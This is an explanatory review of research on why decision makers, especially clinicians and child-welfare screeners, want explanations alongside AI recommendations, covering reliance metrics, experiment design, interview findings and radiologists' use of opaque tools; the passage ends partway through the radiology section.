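# Why decision makers want explanations and not just recommendations from AI systems: evidence from human-AI decision studies

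## How AI-advised decisions work and how they are studied

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final choice. Doctors use such advice to diagnose patients, judges use it to set bail and lenders use it to approve loans. The person usually has to answer for the result, yet many systems offer only a recommendation, in the form of an answer, a score or an alert, perhaps with a confidence figure but without reasons. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to supply those reasons. In this field, an explanation is information given with an output about why the system produced it or what in the case supports it.

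Studies of explanations measure whether people want them, whether they persuade people to accept an AI's output, or whether people decide better with them. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a doctor can like an explanation, follow it and still make the wrong decision. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that hardly any papers in the field test their explanations on people, so most measure none of these outcomes.

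### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an emergency doctor sees a 70-year-old woman who has a fever and has become confused. The doctor has to decide whether she has sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. An AI system reads her pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values from the hospital record and estimates her risk at 70%. The doctor knows the same measurements, as well as things that aren't in the record, such as how grey she looks and what her daughter says about her normal state of mind. The doctor then orders antibiotics or waits. If the choice turns out badly, the family and the hospital will question the doctor.

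*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the same sequence in two steps. The AI makes a recommendation on an individual case, possibly with an explanation. A person then decides, using the features of the case, the recommendation and any explanation.

The doctor cannot know whether the system is right when making the decision. Test results may take a day or two, and in some cases nobody ever finds out. The doctor can try to verify the output by checking it against the facts of the case or their own knowledge, but a figure of 70% on its own gives them very little to check.

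### What the system puts out

Outputs come in several forms, and the form affects how easily a person can disagree. A score leaves the person to decide what number is high enough to act on. For example, Prescience, a system described in the review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, uses operating-room sensors to estimate, in real time, the risk that a patient under anaesthetic will run short of oxygen in the blood (hypoxaemia). An alert interrupts the person when a threshold is crossed, as when a monitor warns an anaesthetist that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. If the system gives a single answer, such as the grade of a brain tumour on an MRI scan, a doctor who rejects it has to come up with an alternative alone. A ranked list supplies alternatives. For a breathless patient, it might put heart failure first, then pneumonia, then a clot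 in the lung. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on human-AI decisions and found that most systems show only the top prediction.

Explanations vary more. One kind is feature importance, a list of the inputs that pushed a prediction up or down, with their weights. Prescience shows such a list with its risk score. An anaesthetist might see that a patient's weight adds eight points to the risk and her healthy lungs take three off. SHAP, a common way to compute these weights, in principle adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and, for each input, averages how far the prediction moves when it is added.

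A heat map does a similar job for images, using an overlay to mark the regions that most influenced the model's output, such as the patch of lung on a chest X-ray that contributed most to a finding of pneumonia. The most common technique, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly the output depends on each region of the last image-processing layer in a neural network. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. In 37 of them, the explanations were heat maps or other displays of what influenced the model.

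Two other forms of explanation give the person something to compare. One is a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. Lai and colleagues cite a tool that finds images resembling the one a pathologist is examining for prostate cancer. The other is a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction. If a model has labelled an X-ray as pneumonia, the counterfactual could be the same X-ray altered just enough for the model to label it "healthy".

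Language models have made written reasoning easy to produce. A model might write that the confused woman's lactate is high, her blood pressure is falling and her urine sample points to an infection. The doctor can check each of those claims in the chart. The explanation may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what produced the output, because a model can write a plausible justification for an answer it reached some other way. SHAP weights have a milder form of this problem, since they approximate the model from outside. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps the person verify the answer.

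### Good and bad reliance on 100 cases

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Complementary performance is an outcome in which the person and the system together do better than either does alone.

In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person and an AI working separately are both right on 65. Only the AI is right on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 5, so the AI alone scores 85 and the person alone 75. If the person sees the AI's answer before choosing, and ends up right on 80 of the 85 cases where the AI is right, the person's final score depends on how many of the AI's 15 errors they catch.

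| | AI alone | Person alone | Advised person who catches 4 errors | Advised person who catches 8 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, where the AI is right (85 cases) | 85 | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| Right, where the AI is wrong (15 cases) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Total right | 85 | 75 | 84 | 88 |

With 4 errors caught, the person has rejected right advice 5 times and followed wrong advice 11 times. The advice did them good, because they scored 75 without it. But 84 is less than the AI would have scored with nobody in the room. With 8 errors caught the pair scores 88 and beats both. The pair's score is the AI's score, minus the right answers that the person rejects, plus the errors that the person corrects: 85 − 5 + 4 = 84, or 85 − 5 + 8 = 88. (Even a person who always picked the better of the two answers would stop at 95.)

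A total score doesn't show how the person used the AI's advice. Someone who accepts every answer without looking scores 85, one more than the person who catches 4 errors, despite over-relying on every mistake the AI makes. Agreement with the AI is a worse measure, because the person who scores 84 agrees on 91 cases and the person who scores 88 agrees on only 87. Much of that agreement has nothing to do with the advice, since the person and the AI would have given the same answer independently on 70 of the 100 cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this problem about studies that treat agreement as reliance.

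Researchers get round this by asking for the person's own answer first, then showing the advice and allowing a change. The informative cases are the 30 where the person and the AI disagree. If people change an answer only when the AI disagrees with it, the person who scores 84 switched to right advice in 15 of 20 cases but kept their own right answer in only 4 of 10. The person who scores 88 kept theirs in 8 of 10. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this answer-first procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. However, asking for an answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface that makes people think before they can accept advice, so the procedure may improve the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Raees and Papangelis also found that 13 of the studies reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Measuring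 only over-reliance would favour an interface that made people suspicious of all advice.

Grading reliance by outcome also has a problem, which Fok and Weld illustrate with two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. Accepting the same advice on the same evidence then counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other. Fok and Weld would rather grade the strategy, calling reliance appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. Most experiments grade by outcome, which is workable over many cases but seems unfair for a single decision. A doctor who accepts a rare wrong recommendation from an excellent system has relied on it sensibly but still has to account for what happened.

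### Why an experiment needs three arms

An AI's explanation almost always comes with an answer, so any effect on people's decisions may be due to the answer alone. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs one group that decides without AI, one that sees only the AI's answer, and one that sees the answer with an explanation. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the answer, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding an explanation.

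Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran the design in its plain form. They recruited 300 people through an online crowd-work site and gave each of them 50 descriptions of real people to classify. Half of the participants judged whether a defendant had gone on to reoffend within two years, and half whether someone had a high income. Within each half, 50 people saw no prediction, 50 saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short if-then rule explaining it. (The predictions tended to help; the rules added nothing that the experiment could detect.)

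Without a group that sees only the AI's answer, a study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. Suppose unaided people score 75 and people given an answer with an explanation score 84. If people given the answer alone would also have scored 84, the explanation added nothing, and if they would have scored 88, it lowered scores. A study without the answer-only group would report the same nine-point gain in both cases.

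Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The prediction alone accounts for more than five points of the six-point gain, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Yet Ud Din and colleagues include the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results when they count 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions with explainable AI. That count mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of the AI's answers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

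The AI's score on its own also matters when interpreting these studies. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies that had credited explanations with improving human decisions, and found that in each one the AI alone would have outperformed the person and AI together. In one of these studies, on hypoxaemia, doctors scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the explained AI, and the AI alone scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their score, even an explanation that merely stops them from checking its advice.

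For this reason, a good experiment reports results separately for cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did so, using four groups to vary the written explanation independently of the form of the advice. It found a gain of two to four points in overall appropriate reliance but no measurable improvement in overriding wrong advice. Some researchers also want a placebo group, which gets text or graphics that look like an explanation but carry no useful information. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies. Most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations.

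### What each kind of study can show

Researchers use interviews and questionnaires to learn what people want and why. A doctor can tell an interviewer that a score came too late to be useful, or that nobody could tell her what it was based on. Accuracy figures don't measure either problem. But people often misjudge what helps them. One study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of explanatory output and found that they often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations. Of the 51 studies in that review, 21 relied only on expert inspection or clinicians' opinions, so they could not show whether an explanation changed a diagnosis.

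In a vignette study, professionals decide written or pictured cases instead of treating real patients. The researchers know the right answers, can assign explanations at random and can plant wrong advice to see who follows it. No other method gives such direct evidence on over-reliance. But wrong decisions don't hurt anyone, and participants won't have to justify their choices. These studies also usually lack time pressure, interruptions and months of experience with the same system.

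Much of the experimental literature is even further from practice because its participants are not professionals. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers. Lai and colleagues found that studies seldom used experts even when the task required expertise, and that researchers often chose a task because a dataset was available, which is one reason so many studies concern reoffending. The papers in their survey, mostly from 2018 to 2021, used simple statistical models more often than deep neural networks, and in some the researchers made up the AI's output by hand. These experiments can still show how people react to advice of a known quality, but they are a weak guide to how often a current system would be wrong or how convincing its errors would look.

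Only field deployments, which put a system into real care, can show whether staff use it on a busy shift and whether patients do better. The anaesthesiology review describes a randomised trial by Wijnberge and colleagues of a system that warned of falling blood pressure during surgery. Patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when the system was in use and 32.7 minutes under standard care. That is a large benefit, but the trial compared the whole system with standard care, so it does not show what any single part of the display contributed. Researchers also cannot plant wrong advice when the patients are real. It can even be hard to tell whether an alert was correct. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked.

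Behaviour in the field can also be hard to interpret. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an accurate model's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, with heat maps, during routine work. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have distrusted the model, ignored it, or already agreed with it, and only asking them would show which.

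## What users say is missing from a bare recommendation

Researchers were asking doctors what they wanted from advisory programs well before machine learning reached hospitals. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about "consultation systems", computer programs that would advise on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians read 15 statements about what such a program should do and marked how far they agreed with each, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Nine of the 15 average ratings were:

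| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
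| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the physicians' demands, and they disagreed about it less than about any other. Academics and private practitioners made similar demands, although they disagreed about how computers would affect medicine.

The score of −0.45 doesn't mean that doctors were indifferent to accuracy, because the statement they rated included the word "never". A doctor who knows that every colleague makes mistakes would disagree with it, but could still refuse to use a program that was wrong in one case out of five. The list had no statement about whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist, so the survey can't be used to rank explanation against ordinary accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe also concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically,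 even a very accurate one. That may be true, but the survey didn't test it, because respondents had no actual program to accept or reject.

The sample leaned towards doctors who were curious about computers. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford University tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, 41% of the 149 who received the questionnaire. In a footnote, Teach and Shortliffe cautioned against generalising to the whole country, though in their recommendations they saw no reason to expect a national survey to give very different results. Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, with the demands ranked in the same order, so learning more about the programs seems to have made doctors ask more of them.

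Many medical programs of that period applied rules written by experts, so they could give a faithful explanation with almost no extra work by listing the rules they had used. Even so, Shortliffe and Clancey (1984), in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, conceded that no existing system met all six of the physicians' top demands. Most models that learn from hospital records contain no such list for a doctor to read, but the demand for explanations remains. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

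### Four requests under one word

Much of the evidence since 2019 comes from interviews with small groups, usually of 8 to 21 people. The participants are often volunteers who are already interested in AI. These interviews show what kinds of things people ask for, but they are poor evidence of how common each request is.

People in these interviews use "explanation" to mean at least four different things. An emergency doctor whose system estimates a 70% risk of sepsis in a confused, feverish woman might want any of them.

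| Request | What the doctor might ask | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for this case | Which of her measurements raised the risk? | The inputs that mattered most, with their weights |
| Evidence that the system works | How often is it right in a hospital like mine? | Trial results and local error rates |
| Known limits | Did it learn from patients like her? | A description of the training patients, with exclusions and warnings |
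| What to do next | Which test would settle the question? | A suggested test or action |

SHAP weights and heat maps address only the request for reasons. Even with excellent SHAP charts, a hospital's doctors might still lack the trial results they had asked for.

### Reasons for this case

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care clinicians and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, all already familiar with machine-learning tools. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom the system ranked as high-risk. In both scenarios the system's assessment contradicts the clinician's, so either the clinician or the system has missed something.

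The clinicians wanted to see which inputs had led to the prediction, so they could compare them with their own reading of the patient and justify the decision to patients and colleagues. One junior clinician said that a bare number would still count for something, but less than a number whose meaning was clear. A senior emergency clinician said that if the model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous".

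Clinicians wanted to see the inputs that affected a patient's follow-up, rather than a complete list. Age may be an important input, but showing it doesn't help if patients of every age get the same follow-up. Intensive care clinicians also asked which change in the patient's state had led to the prediction. Blood pressure that has been low all day means something different from blood pressure that was normal an hour ago and is now low, and a list of current values with weights doesn't show the difference.

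Those clinicians were imagining a system, but Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed people who had worked with an unexplained score for years. In 2016 the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home within two years and shows a score from 1 to 20. Call screeners weigh the score with what the caller has told them and recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A supervisor who wants to close a case that scores 18 or more must go through an override procedure.

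The researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most of these workers knew very little about what data the tool used, and one asked the interviewer how the tool worked. The county had published documentation for the public but deliberately told the workers little, because administrators feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

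The workers investigated the tool themselves. They bet with each other on what a score would be. Some ran the tool with and without a particular family member and compared the results, which amounts to making a counterfactual explanation by hand. One screener wanted an official way to remove items and see the resulting score.

Screeners had practical uses for an explanation of the score. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who, as the screener knew, was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, screeners suspected that a high score reflected repeated reports by parents in a dispute with each other. Workers who can see that a score of 19 depends on such facts have a good reason to discount it. Otherwise they have to guess, and supervisors described discussing such scores with colleagues because nothing in the allegations seemed to account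 for them.

In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), the same research group showed 12 of the county's workers ideas for redesigning the tool. The workers liked designs that would help them understand the score, control it or give feedback on it. They were uneasy about seeing similar past cases, partly because they objected to statistical prediction itself and doubted that other families' histories should bear on the current case. The Toronto clinicians also had little enthusiasm for similar cases when time was short, and pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways. Some were still curious about what colleagues had done for a similar patient and how it turned out.

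Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. A bare score can apparently improve decisions on an important measure even when the workers who use it feel that something is missing.

Clinicians comparing forms of explanation tend to prefer ones they can read quickly. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure, based on seven measurements and explained in three ways. Most preferred a SHAP chart because its graphics were intuitive. They found "anchors", short if-then rules that are enough to fix the prediction, too superficial. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians compared explanations of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed and, according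 to Haas and colleagues, also favoured SHAP for its simplicity. Both groups are too small to settle which display is best, and neither study tested whether the preferred display led to better decisions.

### Evidence that the system works

Some clinicians would rather see a system's track record before its reasoning. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Nine of the 14 mentioned evidence and clinical usefulness as a source of trust. One doctor said they would trust a system sooner if it had been shown to consistently outperform clinicians in the same type of hospital, with similar electronic records. A SHAP chart describes a single prediction, so it can't show how well the system performs overall.

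Doctors also want figures they can use. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI, showing them three standard formats for documenting a model (two short summary sheets and a checklist for academic papers). The clinicians had trouble with the most common measure of performance, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad for a particular question.

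Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and that at the chosen threshold a model flags 80% of them and 10% of the healthy patients. It produces 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its alerts are wrong. Moving the threshold would change both numbers but not the AUC. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know how many alerts are correct and how many are false, which is why the clinicians in the Dutch study asked for sensitivity, specificity and false positives. They also wanted someone to tell them when a result was good enough to act on. That is harder to answer because it depends on how much the treatment would harm a patient who was flagged by mistake.

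People seem to start using a system because of published evidence, then decide from personal experience whether to keep using it. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed said that measures such as sensitivity mattered at first, but that continued use would depend on whether the tool was repeatedly right about their own patients. This test is understandable but weak for rare events, because a doctor who sees three cardiac arrests a year would need a long time to tell a good predictor from a mediocre one.

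### Known limits

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to understand individual predictions, but they also asked for general information at the outset, including the system's strengths and weaknesses, its "point of view" and what its designers had optimised it to do. Doctors usually have similar background on a colleague they ask for a second opinion. They may know that the colleague is quick to diagnose cancer in borderline samples, or trained where the disease was rare.

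How designers tuned a system can change how a doctor should read every output. A system tuned to miss as few cancers as possible will raise many false alarms, so its "no cancer" results deserve more weight than its "cancer" results. Even a faithful heat map on one slide would not reveal this.

The Dutch clinicians' questions about limits were mostly about whether a model applied to their patient. They wanted to know where the training patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One asked whether a model trained on patients at one stage of cancer would suit patients at another. Mingels and colleagues describe a case in which researchers misapplied a tool called INFLUENCE, which other developers had built to estimate the risk of breast cancer returning in women who had completed curative treatment. The researchers used it for decisions about initial treatment,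 and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. The reasons for an individual estimate could still have looked sensible, because the error was in using the tool for that decision.

Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians would tolerate a model's inaccuracy if they knew the reason for it. For example, if they knew the model lacked part of a patient's history, they could allow for that. They also treated a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and suggested that a system could alert them only when its certainty was very high, which would spare staff some of the alarms they had learned to dismiss. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians also asked for a level of certainty or a warning about possible bias.

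Clinicians disagree about how firmly a system should enforce its limits. Some developers in the Dutch study wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the intended group. One clinician replied that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests, and that a doctor should judge whether the model applies. The clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings, because several expected colleagues to ignore them.

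### What to do next

An alert that a patient is deteriorating gives a nurse cause for concern but no guidance on what to do. Ten of the 14 clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate. They had less use for well-known risks, such as a long hospital stay. A junior nurse wanted the system to flag suspected sepsis instead of a temperature or heart rate. The Toronto clinicians gave low priority to explanations that would not affect what they did next. Tonekaboni and colleagues connect this with earlier hospital warning systems, including one for sepsis, that often raised alerts when staff had nothing to act on.

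The cardiovascular professionals in the study by Haas and colleagues valued counterfactuals for showing which changes would lower a patient's predicted risk. But a change that lowers the model's risk score may not help the patient. If a model associates a low sodium level with worsening heart failure, a higher level would lower the score, yet raising the patient's sodium might leave the heart no better or do harm. Haas and colleagues therefore warn that treatment ideas based on counterfactuals need careful constraint.

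A suggested treatment is a second recommendation, and the doctor may want reasons for it too. A senior Australian doctor was happy for a system to list which patients to see first but did not trust it to choose drugs or doses. In five of the studies covered by *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of hospital staff's views, health professionals raised concerns about their autonomy. They wanted to be able to overrule the system, and some feared that regulators would use it to standardise care against a clinician's judgement. Health professionals therefore welcome some guidance on what to do next, but probably less so when it would be hard to refuse.

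### First trust and later trust

Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians are new to a system, and less as they gain experience and see it perform well. Eleven of the 14 interviewees linked trust to repeated exposure, consistent performance and outcomes they could check. Some also thought the need for explanation varied with the task and the person. A proposal to move a patient to another ward needs little explanation, while a diagnosis that could easily be confused with another needs more. Two interviewees expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff do.

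The conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on what people expected to happen after long use. Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person once, in 2024, and none reported having worked with an AI-driven support tool. Eleven had used simpler tools, and three still worked with paper charts. The evidence from Allegheny County points the other way. Workers there had used their tool for years and still wanted to know how it reached its scores, perhaps because they kept seeing scores that surprised them. Familiarity may reduce users' desire for explanations only when the system's outputs mostly make sense to them.

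In the Australian interviews, clinicians also saw correct predictions that two patients would deteriorate, each with two explanations produced by different methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the second left it out. The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much. They planned to examine the patient anyway, and one doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion.

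This suggests that they used the explanation to decide what to check and did not need it to describe the model faithfully. However, every prediction in the exercise was correct, so it could not show whether an odd explanation would have made them more wary of a false alarm, which is where a disagreement between methods would matter most.

### What added explanations do to acceptance

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports a vignette study with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They decided each case, saw a system's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation.

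The researchers measured acceptance as the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first orders two units of blood, sees a recommendation of six and settles on five, the weight is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

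| Average score | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose with each addition. Senior faculty had given the bare result the least weight, 0.34 on average, but also reached 0.73 with the full explanation. This fits what clinicians say in interviews, that they want medical reasons in medical language, which a chart of weights only partly provides. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the clinical language because the third version contained everything in the second plus more text, and there was no placebo version.

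Weight of advice measures how far doctors accepted the advice, not how accurate their decisions were. In the blood example, it is 0.75 whether the patient turns out to need six units or two. The results therefore show that explanations made the advice more persuasive, but not whether they improved the doctors' decisions.

Versions that users liked more did not always persuade them more. Among participants from surgical departments, trust rose between the barest and the fullest version, and satisfaction rose from 18.0 to 31.0. Their acceptance of the advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change small enough to be due to chance. Across all participants, though, people who reported more trust and satisfaction tended to accept more advice. But Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite another clinical study, by Nagendran and colleagues, that found no correlation between how useful clinicians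 said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

### Accuracy or reasons

The clearest evidence against putting explanations first comes from people who have to rank them against accuracy. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, because staff had to find out what was wrong with the patient anyway. The group's main worry about trust was false alarms, which no explanation would make up for. In two studies in the review of hospital staff's views, participants wanted to understand the model's output but had no interest in understanding the model itself.

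The general public seems to have similar priorities. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) surveyed non-experts and found that they valued AI systems whose decisions people can understand, most of all when the stakes were high. But when respondents had to give up some accuracy to get such a system, they put accuracy first, including in high-stakes situations.

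These answers conflict with a simple reading of the 1981 survey, in which explanation ranked first and perfect diagnosis near the bottom. But respondents in 1981 did not have to choose between explanation and accuracy, and the later respondents were members of the public who would not have to defend the decision. The questions also concern different choices. Someone choosing between two systems for a hospital has good reason to prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes. A doctor looking at a single alert is not choosing between systems. Even if she knows the system is right nine times out of ten, she does not know whether it is right this time, and she may want reasons because she hopes they will help her tell.

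## What reasons do for the person who must answer for the decision

Shortliffe and colleagues argued that advisory programs should explain their advice, because doctors would seldom go back to a human consultant who gave dogmatic advice and refused to defend it. A doctor can ask a consultant whether he allowed for the patient's kidney disease, and can treat a vague answer as a warning. The doctor can't question a bare recommendation this way.

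*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder et al., 2024) points out that doctors often rely on intuition or implicit bias when deciding whom to admit to intensive care, and that people rarely hold them to the standard of explanation they expect of AI. A consultant may also think of reasons after forming an opinion. Those reasons are still useful because the doctor can check them against the patient, and because the consultant shares the blame if they are wrong. An AI system can also give the doctor reasons to check, but it can't share the blame.

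### Five uses of a reason

Reasons help most obviously when the person and the system disagree. Suppose the emergency doctor thinks the confused, feverish woman has a simple urinary infection, while the system puts her risk of sepsis at 70%. With only the number, the doctor has to decide whether to trust the system or herself. Reasons give her facts to check. If the system also shows a high lactate result that came back ten minutes ago, she can look at it and change her mind. If it shows a very low blood pressure that a nurse recorded while the cuff was slipping, she can measure again.

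A reason can also reveal that the system lacks relevant information. Suppose the system rates the woman's risk at only 20%, mainly because her pulse is normal. Her doctor knows that she takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and can hide the racing pulse of a serious infection. If the system has no access to her prescriptions, the doctor has good grounds to treat the estimate as too low. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe a clinician making the same kind of correction, distrusting a prediction because the explanation shows that a worrying laboratory result was treated as harmless.

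Doctors have to justify their choices to other people. If a patient's daughter asks why her mother needs strong antibiotics, "the computer said 70%" is a poor answer. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) argues that for informed consent, a doctor should at least be able to tell a patient what information the system uses, what it produces and how it learned from examples. That describes the system in general, but doesn't explain why this patient needs the antibiotics.

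*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help clinicians justify a decision even if it only approximates the model's reasoning. This holds for justifying treatment. A high lactate supports giving antibiotics whether or not it raised the model's score, so a doctor can cite it as a reason for treatment, but she can honestly say it was the reason for the alert only if the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning.

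If a case goes to court, jurors may consider how the doctor used the system as well as the result. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) describes research suggesting that who jurors consider responsible for a diagnostic error can depend on whether the radiologist reviewed the images once or twice when using AI.

Reasons can also help decision makers with later cases. A junior doctor who missed a case of sepsis learns little from the system's high score. If the display shows that the patient's breathing rate had been climbing for six hours, she can watch for that pattern in future. She can also learn about the system. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care, partly from whether a priest had visited. A doctor who knows this will be careful with the model's predictions if the hospital changes its arrangements for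 religious visits. But doctors may learn the wrong lesson if an explanation is unfaithful.

Finally, reasons help decision makers keep control of the decision. Suppose a hospital expects doctors to give antibiotics whenever the score passes a threshold, unless they record a reason not to. The doctor formally makes the choice, but if she doesn't know what produced the score, she has little to put in the record. Supervisors in Allegheny County who had to override an unexplained score were in a similar position. Cinà and colleagues see explanations as protection against this loss of control. They fear that without them, clinicians could end up merely carrying out interventions that trials have shown to be effective.

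### Three radiology departments with opaque tools

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines how professionals manage when AI gives them no reasons. The researchers followed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital over ten months in 2019. They observed more than 500 hours of work, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses (some made without AI) and held 33 interviews.

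The chest, breast and children's imaging departments each used a different AI tool based on neural networks, and none of the tools explained its output. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output. In all three departments, the radiologist's opinion differed from the tool's output in most of the cases the researchers saw.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
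|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans with many thin slices and adjustable contrast | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| AI output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspicious spots | An age in years and months, labelled normal or abnormal |
| Radiologists' own doubt | High, mostly about missing a nodule | High, mostly about whether a spot was malignant | Fairly low |
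| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the marked area closely | Glanced at it and moved on | Looked at the same X-ray again |
| Effect on the final diagnosis | Regularly changed it | Rarely changed it | Rarely changed it |

The chest radiologists investigated each unexpected circle by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. One of them found three circles on areas he had passed over, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised that two circles marked normal bone that can look like a nodule, and checking them made him more confident in his diagnosis. When the tool failed to load for one scan, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited.

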